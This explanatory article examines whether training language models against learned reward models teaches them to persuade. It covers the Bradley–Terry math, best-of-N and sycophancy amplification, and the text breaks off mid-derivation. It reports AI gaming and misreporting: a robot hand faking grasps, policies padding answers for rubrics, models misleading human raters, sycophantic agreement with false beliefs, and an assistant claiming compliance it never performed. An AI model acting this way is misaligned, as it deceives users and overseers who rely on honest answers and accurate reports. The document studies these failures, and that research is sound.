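# Does optimizing a language model against a learned reward model train it to persuade?

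## What is a reward model, and how does it stand in for a human rater?

A reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a single number, or score, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models in which people compare a limited number of answers and the reward model then scores far more in their place. Training adjusts the language model, called the policy, to raise this score. Because the score predicts approval, the policy can raise its score by producing answers that look right to the people whose judgments the reward model imitates, whether or not the answers are right.

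In an early case from robotics, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators watched short videos and chose the better attempt. Instead of gripping the object, the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the camera, so that the videos seemed to show a successful attempt. As the later forum post *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out, the evaluators had only one camera angle, from which a hand in the line of sight looks the same as a grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Before this fix, the network that predicted the evaluators' choices was already working as designed, since it predicted approval and the evaluators did approve.

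### From comparisons to a score

The method behind the robot hand dates from the same year. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as a backflip. A person could in principle have rewarded every attempt by hand, but reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would be too expensive. The researchers therefore collected human judgments on a small sample and trained a network to predict the rest. *Learning through human feedback*, the announcement from their partner laboratory DeepMind, calls this network a "reward predictor", which is perhaps a clearer name than "reward model".

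The system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted and adjusted its behavior to raise the predicted reward. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and either picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model updated its predictions to fit all the choices so far. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. Training the backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

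*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure for language models in four stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. The model then produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters (the people who judge answers to produce training data) say which they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons. Finally, developers train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the same procedure for text summaries, with raters choosing between candidate summaries, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a forum digest of that work.

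A reward model is usually a language model with one part replaced, so that it outputs a single number after the last word of the answer instead of predicting the next word. Microsoft, for example, made one by fine-tuning its own base model, according to Lockwood's engineering notes.

To turn choices into numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

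P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the formula reproduces that share when r(A) − r(B) equals ln(0.73/0.27), about 0.99. Equal scores would predict 50%, and a difference twice as large would predict 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. At a difference of 0.99, each vote for A adds −ln 0.73 (0.31) to the training loss and each vote for B adds −ln 0.27 (1.31). This difference gives the lowest total loss over the 100 votes.

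Adding 10 to every answer's score would not change any prediction, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards. The score also doesn't show why raters disagree. If a hundred raters each waver and choose an answer 73% of the time, the score difference is 0.99, the same as if 73 of them love its style and 27 dislike it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses the term "compression" for reducing many context-dependent values to one number. To account separately for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however far apart two clips' scores are.

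### From a score to a trained policy

With the reward model in place, the policy could simply chase the highest score. Developers usually add a charge for moving away from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as follows:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer that the policy produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over possible answers have moved from their starting values. The constant β sets the optimization pressure. A large β weakens the penalty on this movement, so the policy can move further for a high score. (Many papers, including the survey by Wang and colleagues, multiply the penalty by β instead, so a large β strengthens it.) The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of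 answer that raters compared, where the reward model's predictions have some support.

In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is its old one times exp(β × r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This example assumes that A and B from above are the only possible answers and that the starting model gives each half the time. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With β = 5, it gives A 99.3% of the time. The policy then almost always uses a style that more than a quarter of the raters voted against, even though the reward model represents the raters' preferences accurately.

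Actual training approximates this in small steps. To train its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) drew a group of answers to each prompt (typically up to 128), scored each one and subtracted the group's average score. The update then raised the probability of words in above-average answers and lowered the probability of words in below-average ones. Microsoft's published objective clips the change in each word's probability instead of including a drift penalty. Clipping restrains single updates more than total drift.

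A reward model can also steer answers without any training. In best-of-N, a system draws N answers from a model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N applies more optimization pressure. On average, the returned answer falls at the N/(N+1) quantile of the model's own score distribution, which is the 80th percentile for N = 4 and above the 98th for N = 64. Because the model's weights don't change, best-of-N can only return answers that the model already gives sometimes. If the selected answers look more convincing than they should, the cause is how the reward model ranks the candidates and how much the candidates vary.

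Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It uses the ideal solution above to write the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits the policy directly to the raters' comparisons.

### Training reward, human approval and correctness

An answer can be evaluated in three ways. The *training reward* is the score that the policy is trained to raise. *Human approval* is a real person's judgment of the answer. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right, regardless of who judges it. Wang and colleagues use two quantities, a true objective and a proxy for it, and count every gap between them as room for exploitation. Studying persuasion also requires separating approval from correctness, because a person can approve of a wrong answer or reject a right one.

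In the robot-hand case, the training reward and human approval agreed, and both were wrong about the grasp. A reward model can also fail by itself, giving a high score to an answer that hardly any rater would accept, typically because the answer resembles nothing in the comparisons the model was trained on. Both failures are reward-model exploitation, meaning that the training reward rises without a matching gain in what it was supposed to measure. Only the robot-hand kind is a serious candidate for persuasion of people, because an answer that misleads the raters would also mislead a reader.

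Developers train on the first mark because the other two take too long to collect or are unavailable. Training for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) generates 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 answers, at every step. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to judge a pair of two-second clips. At that rate, one person would need about two to three hours to judge every answer from one step, and an essay takes longer to read than a clip takes to watch. A program can quickly check the correctness of arithmetic or of code that has tests, but no such program exists for advice, explanations or summaries.

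### What carries over from the raters, and what does not

A reward model learns about quality only from raters' choices. Anything that sways raters in the same direction often enough will affect the score, including their tastes and shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that solutions to mathematical problems are, because raters produce them under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues name an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as features that win approval and are easy to learn. If raters cannot see depth in a video, or do not know the law that an answer cites, a network cannot learn from their choices to detect errors in either.

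Raters' random mistakes do less harm than a leaning they share. With enough data, accidental errors in opposite directions cancel out, but a shared leaning remains. Shapira and colleagues make this point when they describe any systematic tilt in a learned reward as a statistical footprint of the feedback behind it.

In other respects the network is a worse judge than the raters it learned from. A rater who doubts a quotation can look it up, but the usual reward model has only the prompt and the answer. It also computes its score in one fixed pass, so it cannot stop to work through an argument as a rater can, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore classes it with fast, intuitive judgment. It keeps no memory of earlier answers. A person who met the same reassuring phrase in a thousand answers would probably come to discount it, but the network scores the phrase as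 highly the thousandth time as the first. Raters on a quota may check nothing either, however, and the network then reproduces their lack of checking.

The network also has no way to register that the policy has changed. Its parameters stay fixed during training unless someone collects new comparisons, while the policy moves toward answers that raters never saw. Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering comparisons only at the start, and in these runs a program that knew the task's true reward made the choices in place of a person. In the game of Pong the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and so kept up extremely long volleys. They concluded that human feedback has to continue alongside the training. A human target of persuasion can grow wary in the course of a conversation, and a frozen reward model cannot, which makes it an unusually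 easy one. (How far quality falls when a policy presses hard on a fixed reward model is a question for a later section.)

### How well reward models and raters agree

Raters are not very consistent even with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The overall figure could be off by ten points in either direction because the sample is small, but it hardly suggests that the raters held firm opinions.

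People agree with each other about as often. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about art and daily life. A system trained on these labels picked the preferred report in 65.7% of held-out pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as the practical ceiling for any such system, but a model that has learned what most experts prefer can match their majority more often than one expert matches another, because individual experts' quirks don't affect its choices.

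Results for reward models vary a good deal. *DualEval* (2026) checked two of them against people's choices between chatbot answers, leaving out ties, so that guessing would score 50%:

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

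The better model predicts a person's judgments about as accurately as people predict each other's, though the prompts and raters differ between the studies. The public model is not much better than guessing on code.

Another comparison suggests that reward models share errors. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared several reward models' rankings of arbitrary things, such as bike lanes and sliced bread, with rankings from a website where people vote between pairs of them. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between one model and another. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the public ordered about 64% of pairs the same way, and two models about 78%. This is weak evidence about RLHF, because the voters had pictures and other context that the models lacked, and ranking things differs from judging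 answers. Still, if several reward models differ from people in the same way, comparing the models with each other will not reveal the difference.

All these figures describe answers that existed before anyone trained a policy against the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that its reference evaluator agrees with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, but adds that this does not establish agreement on what a policy writes after optimization. A reward model that is wrong about one pair in four may do no harm when it only scores existing answers. But a policy trained against that reward model moves toward the answers it overrates, because they get the highest scores.

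### Reward models in 2026

When a program can check the result, developers now usually use that check instead of a learned score. In Microsoft AI's report, which describes a typical setup, the reward comes from running code, a prompted AI judge or a trained reward model, depending on the subject.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe published in September, relies mostly on tests, rules and AI judges. It ends with RLHF against a classical reward model, an open Bradley–Terry-style model with eight billion parameters. This stage aims for concise, helpful and harmless final answers, for which no automatic check exists. It comes last because a learned reward is easy to exploit and a late stage gives the policy less time to do so. The stage uses no new human labels, so the people whose preferences the reward model learned have presumably never read the policy's output.

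Other developers have moved to two kinds of language-model judge. A language-model grader is a general-purpose model that reads an answer together with written instructions or a checklist and returns a verdict. A generative reward model also writes out its assessment, but developers have trained it on preference data. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives a conversation and two candidate answers, and analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of each before giving scores and a ranking. Its training data include people's votes between chatbot answers, so human raters still influence its scores indirectly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) likewise uses a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, and trains it on preference pairs with a loss like the one for single-number models.

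*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the single-number reward model altogether. The policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and developers train its judging along with its answering, using only a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) uses all the types together. It reports that single-number models give steady, efficient signals but make it easier for the policy to exploit superficial patterns, while generative models resist this better but give less steady signals. *Nemotron 3 Nano* makes a similar claim for generative models, based on earlier studies. These are all published recipes, and developers who publish less may be doing something different.

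A judge that can reason has time to think, which removes one of the handicaps described above. But text can still sway it, and Wang and colleagues argue that a policy trained against an AI judge learns to pander to that judge's biases instead of a person's. Explicit criteria do not prevent this. When each prompt in *Rufus-Air* came with about ten rubrics, including some for desirable but not essential content, the policy began to write long, redundant answers to satisfy as many rubrics as possible.

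## What would make exploiting a reward model a case of persuasion?

A policy that pads its answers to satisfy more rubrics raises its training reward, but few people would say that it has persuaded anyone. The robot hand in front of the camera comes closer to persuasion, because it gave the evaluators a false impression and won their votes. Telling such cases apart requires identifying the listener and defining persuasion without assuming a human speaker.

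### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist. It includes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that instills a false belief, but a speaker can also manipulate without deceiving, such as by playing on someone's emotions to get them to act. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits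 and also shames the client about their body.

These definitions apply to a system's outputs and depend on what the outputs are likely to do to people, whatever the system was trying to do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also look at the system that produced them. They describe manipulation along four axes:

- **Incentive:** influencing a person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
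- **Intent:** an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this makes no claim about a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one proposal, the person would have been better off if the system had not acted.

They don't settle which of the four a definition must include, though they think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated.

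Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, define persuasive effectiveness as the receiver's final belief minus their initial belief, where the receiver is whoever the message is meant to influence. If a juror starts out 10% sure of guilt and ends up 60% sure, the effect is 0.5, whether or not the arguments were honest. This measure doesn't carry over directly to RLHF, because a rater has no opinion of an answer before reading it. The nearest equivalent is the change, from before training to after, in how often people judge the policy's answers to be right.

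### The reward model as an audience

In a board game like chess, the rules determine an agent's reward. A chess program can set a trap for its opponent, but it cannot change which positions count as wins. Carroll and colleagues note that systems whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change those people. They cite the game Diplomacy as a case where manipulation is useful, because players have to negotiate alliances. Even there, a player gains by influencing the other players, not by changing the rules that decide who has won. In RLHF, the audience is also the scorer, because the reward is the reward model's estimate of a person's verdict.

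The reward model's estimate depends on reasons, tone and apparent evidence because the raters' judgments did, and training reinforces whatever raises it. If citations raise it, the policy will cite more, whether or not the cited works support its claims. Carroll and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states the general worry that training a system to maximize a reward gives it an incentive to influence the source of that reward by any means possible.

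In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 general-purpose models to judge answers to questions about images, and varied only the accompanying explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when there was no explanation, and 29.7% when there was an ordinary justification. Empty text in the shape of an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, so they were responding to apparent support for the answer and not just to extra text. Arguments written with 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better than the ordinary justification, with a rejection rate of 29.9%.

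The justifications also made the judges reject fewer correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%). Cai and colleagues analyzed this with signal detection theory, which measures a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from its general readiness to accept answers. On average, the judges became readier to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many more wrong answers they accepted. A policy rewarded by such a judge could raise its reward by attaching a plausible explanation to every answer, without getting more answers right.

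This is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because Cai and colleagues did not train a policy and their judges followed written instructions instead of producing a score learned from comparisons. The effect also varied widely. It averaged about 20 points among the open-source judges, but two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them.

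### Objections to the analogy

A policy cannot deceive a reward model under the definition in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019). Deception requires an audience that interprets the message and ends up further from the truth than another available message would have left it, whereas a lie only requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A reward model just turns text into a number and has no beliefs to change.

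One reply is that economists already study receivers who respond to messages by a fixed rule, which a sender can exploit without considering what the receiver believes. This justifies comparing the policy to a persuader, since its best strategy is the same whether or not the receiver has beliefs. But it would still be wrong to say that the reward model was deceived, because only a person who reads the answer can come away with a false belief.

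A more technical objection comes from Carroll and colleagues' account of incentives, in which a system has an incentive to control something if its actions can affect its reward through that thing. With a frozen reward model, the reward is the network's score for the answer. The policy can't raise that score by changing anyone's beliefs, because the raters finished their work before its training began. In this sense it has no incentive to change what people believe. A defender of the analogy can answer that the network represents the raters and rewards whatever would have persuaded them. That is true only to the extent that the network and real people respond alike, which experiments have to establish. The objection loses its force when developers keep collecting ratings during training, or train directly on users' approval, because people's reactions then affect the reward.

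It is also unclear whether the policy is trying to do anything. Many definitions of deception require the speaker to intend to create a belief that the speaker thinks is false, and a policy might produce misleading answers only because similar answers scored well. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers this objection and lists several substitutes for the system's own intention: the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the foreseeable effect, as in negligence law. El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions of AI outputs also require only a likely effect.

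As Carroll and colleagues point out, a definition that doesn't require intent would cover a system that misled someone once, by accident, while trying out random behavior. RLHF differs from such an accident because training strengthens whatever scored well, which makes the behavior systematic. But reward-model exploitation could be systematic without being intentional, just as natural selection gave some harmless flies the stripes of a wasp, which reliably mislead birds although no fly plans to deceive them.

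The most damaging objection is that many exploits would have no effect on a person. Some depend on the reward model's own errors, and AI judges can have preferences that people lack. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which language-model judges penalized expressions of uncertainty but humans did not. A policy trained against such a judge might learn to drop its caveats even if no human reader had minded them. Defenders of the analogy should concede these cases. They can still claim that some exploits work on people too, because the reward model learned a weakness that the raters had.

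The analogy can also be too broad. A correct proof wins approval by giving reasons, so it counts as persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' umbrella term. This is rational persuasion, and good answers should persuade this way. The worry about RLHF concerns gains in approval that do not come from better answers.

### A judge who allows for how the evidence was chosen

Even a perfectly rational listener is open to some persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) showed how much a sender can achieve just by choosing which evidence to produce. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) bases a benchmark of how well language models change opinions on their model.

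In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

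With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she calculates

P(guilty, given an incriminating result) = 30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5

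This is just enough, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100 although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions. A rational judge's beliefs about guilt must average to the 30% she started with, whatever the investigation. If she convicts a share q of the defendants, and must believe each is guilty with probability at least 0.5, her average belief is at least 0.5 × q. That average is 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. If the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, an incriminating result would imply a 30/61 probability of guilt, slightly under half, and the judge would convict nobody.

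Now suppose that a credulous judge treats every incriminating result as proof of guilt, as it would be after a perfect investigation. For 100 defendants, the two judges compare as follows:

| Investigation | Rational judge: convictions | Rational judge: right verdicts | Credulous judge: convictions | Credulous judge: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
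| Incriminates the guilty and 30 innocent people | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Incriminates everyone | 0 | 70 | 100 | 30 |

The rational judge never gets fewer verdicts right than she would by ignoring the prosecutor. The credulous judge can get fewer right, and the prosecutor has no reason to stop at convicting 60 percent of defendants when she is deciding the cases.

The prosecutor's gain from the rational judge also depends on her verdict being all or nothing. If he were rewarded in proportion to her stated probability of guilt, he would gain nothing on average, because her probabilities average 0.3 under every investigation. RLHF rewards the policy in this graded way, since every increase in the score counts. If the score were a rational judge's probability that an answer is right, the average score could rise only if more answers were right. Real scores are not probabilities of correctness,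 but the comparison shows that when the average score rises and correctness stays the same, the scorer has not adjusted for how the policy now chooses its answers.

Unlike the prosecutor, the policy also does not have to report honestly. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI assistants to follow a set procedure, such as opening files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials but never followed the instruction. Shin attributes this to rewards based on text rather than behavior. This explanation rests more on a theoretical argument than on the trials, but a reward model that reads only the text cannot detect whether the policy did what it said it would do.

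### Frozen reward models and credulous receivers

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied what happens when some receivers don't correct for exaggeration as a rational judge would. In one of their examples, a financial analyst knows what a stock is worth and wants investors to value it more highly, so the analyst exaggerates. Sophisticated investors work out by how much and subtract it. Credulous investors take the recommendation literally or apply some other fixed rule to it, and only they end up with false beliefs.

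In one version of the model, the analyst cares about the average response of the whole market. Suppose the stock is worth $10, the analyst wants an average valuation of $12, and a quarter of investors are credulous. The other three quarters are sophisticated, so they will see through the message and value the stock at $10. The credulous quarter must value it at $18 to bring the average up to $12 (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 = 12), so the analyst reports $18.

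A frozen reward model resembles an audience made up entirely of credulous investors, because its scoring rule stays fixed. It is easier to exploit than they are in one respect. The analyst wants a valuation of $12, so he would report $12 to credulous investors and stop there, whereas training rewards a policy for raising its score no matter how high the score already is.

A penalty for drifting from its starting behavior restrains the policy. This works somewhat like the penalty for lying in another version of Kartik and colleagues' model, where bigger lies are penalized more and exaggeration stops once the gain from going further no longer outweighs the added penalty. But the drift penalty applies equally to true and false statements, so it limits how far the policy can move but doesn't favor honesty.

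Developers can partly adjust the reward model to the policy's changed behavior by collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers and retraining the reward model on them. Suppose answers with citations were at first right more often, so raters preferred them and the reward model learned to add one point for a citation. The policy then learns to put a citation in every answer and invents some of them. If raters check the new citations, they will favor answers with citations less strongly, and the retrained reward model should learn to add less than a point for one. If they cannot check, they will probably keep preferring answers with citations, and the new data will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

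Retraining can fail even with careful raters. Once every answer has a citation, both answers in a new comparison get the extra point, which cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula:

(r(A) + 1) − (r(B) + 1) = r(A) − r(B)

The new comparisons therefore contain no information about what having a citation is worth, and the old ones keep the bonus in place. To correct the bonus, developers would have to include some answers without citations. Any correction would also come late, because retraining adjusts the reward model to how the policy behaved when it wrote the answers that raters compared, and the policy can change afterward. The rational judge, in contrast, knows the prosecutor's method before she hears his evidence.

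### A test with three outcomes

Neither the definitions nor the economics can determine whether a particular policy has learned to persuade. Measurements can narrow it down. If training has raised the reward, the other two measures of an answer separate the possibilities:

| Training reward | Human approval | Correctness | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Usually rises | Rises | The model has improved |
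| Rises | Rises | Does not rise | The result is persuasion-like |
| Rises | Falls | Does not rise | The policy has exploited the reward model's own errors |

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an example of the persuasion-like outcome, in which approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two question-answering setups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed.

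For this test, approval has to mean that a person judges the answer to be right. If people only say which answer they like, a clearer layout could raise approval without raising correctness, and the test would count better writing as persuasion. The judges also need to work without the answer key, as ordinary readers do.

Many results will fall between the rows. If correctness rises by 2 points and approval by 10, the model has improved, but its improvement doesn't account for most of the extra approval. It then helps to check whether people accept a larger share of wrong answers than before. If approval and correctness both stay flat, the higher reward has had no visible effect on people and more likely comes from the reward model's own errors. Correctness can also rise while approval falls, for instance when a model starts to contradict mistaken users, and this still counts as an improvement.

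The test measures effects on people but not intention, so its middle outcome is called only "persuasion-like". A policy could produce that outcome by repeating habits that once scored well, or by representing the evaluator and predicting what will win approval. Measured approval and correctness could be the same in both cases, so distinguishing the two requires separate evidence about what the policy computes.

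## Why does agreeing with the user raise the score?

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. It is an obvious candidate for a persuasion-like outcome, because a user who holds a false belief will often judge an answer that repeats it to be right. But training against a reward model can produce sycophancy only if the reward model scores answers that agree with the user above answers that correct the user. Why it would do so is less obvious, since the raters it learned from need not share the user's belief.

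### What raters and reward models chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in human preference data. They first documented the behavior in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

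The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from these comparisons. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points. When an answer agrees with a user's false belief, the agreement therefore raises its chance of being chosen while the falsehood lowers it, and the regression doesn't show which effect is larger.

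Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave the agreeing reply a higher score than the plain correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much agreement alone raises the score, because the plain corrections gave no reasons, while each agreeing reply was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 drafts. Claude 2's reward model usually scored the correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, the ones that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

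Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections over the agreeing replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had a view to defend only if they shared one. Some presumably did, and others may have found the case for the misconception convincing, which would be ordinary persuasion.

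Optimizing against the reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it, and a good explanation has to account for both. Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model made one base model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. The same reward model selected even less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with a request for truthfulness. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes became more common, though the model was already sycophantic when this stage began.

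### How training amplifies a gap in scores

The theory by Shapira and colleagues does this. It starts from the ideal solution to the RLHF goal given earlier, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × r) and divides the result by Z, the average of exp(β × r) over the starting policy's answers. Now let g(x, y) measure any behavior, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The new average of g is the old average of g × exp(β × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

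change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting policy's answers, is positive when answers that show the behavior tend to get larger weights. The same formula applies to other traits, such as length or politeness. It also applies whatever the reason the behavior is correlated with high scores. If a reward model scores a warm tone highly, and agreeing answers happen to be warmer, training will increase agreement even though agreement itself doesn't affect the score.

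When an answer either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree, m₁ the average of exp(β × r) among them, and m₀ the same average among correcting answers. Then

change in share agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose a user states a false belief and 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with it. Every agreeing answer scores 1.0 and every correcting answer scores 0.5. With β = 1, m₁ is e¹ = 2.718 and m₀ is e^0.5 = 1.649, so Z = 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 × 1.649 = 1.970. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.070 / 1.970 = 0.114, from 30% to about 41%. With β = 4, it rises to about 76%.

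A quicker way to get these results is to use odds. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.5), which is 1.65 for β = 1 and 7.39 for β = 4, whatever the odds were at the start. The same score gap therefore has very different effects on different starting policies:

| Agreement before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% |
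| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.73% |

If the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and training hardly changes how often it agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is nearly immune. However, the odds of agreement still grow by the same factor, so with this score gap, a policy that starts at 0.1% would agree half the time at β of about 14. At moderate pressure, the theory predicts that training adds most of its sycophancy on questions where the starting policy sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't.

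Under weak pressure, the change in agreement is approximately β × Cov(g, r). It depends only on average scores, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. Strong pressure gives more influence to rare, very high scores. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while nine out of ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.3), and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 2 it falls to 7%, because the excellent corrections now make up most of the answers. Strong pressure can also increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score worse on average, when a few of them are exceptionally convincing.

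Best-of-N has a formula of its own. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than y. For y to be returned, it has to beat N − 1 other draws, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Apart from ties, this leads to

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Only the order of the scores matters in this formula, so a gap of 0.01 between two answers has the same effect as a gap of 0.5. Suppose again that 30% of answers agree with the user and that each of them outscores every correcting answer. Best-of-N then returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens 51% of the time for N = 2 (1 − 0.7²), 76% for N = 4 and 99.7% for N = 16. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so this percentage rises more slowly with N.

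### From the score gap back to the raters

Optimization pressure amplifies a gap in scores but doesn't create it. In the theory, the gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, for the same reason that comparing two answers with citations cannot show what a citation is worth. Shapira and colleagues summarize these mixed pairs in one statistic:

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

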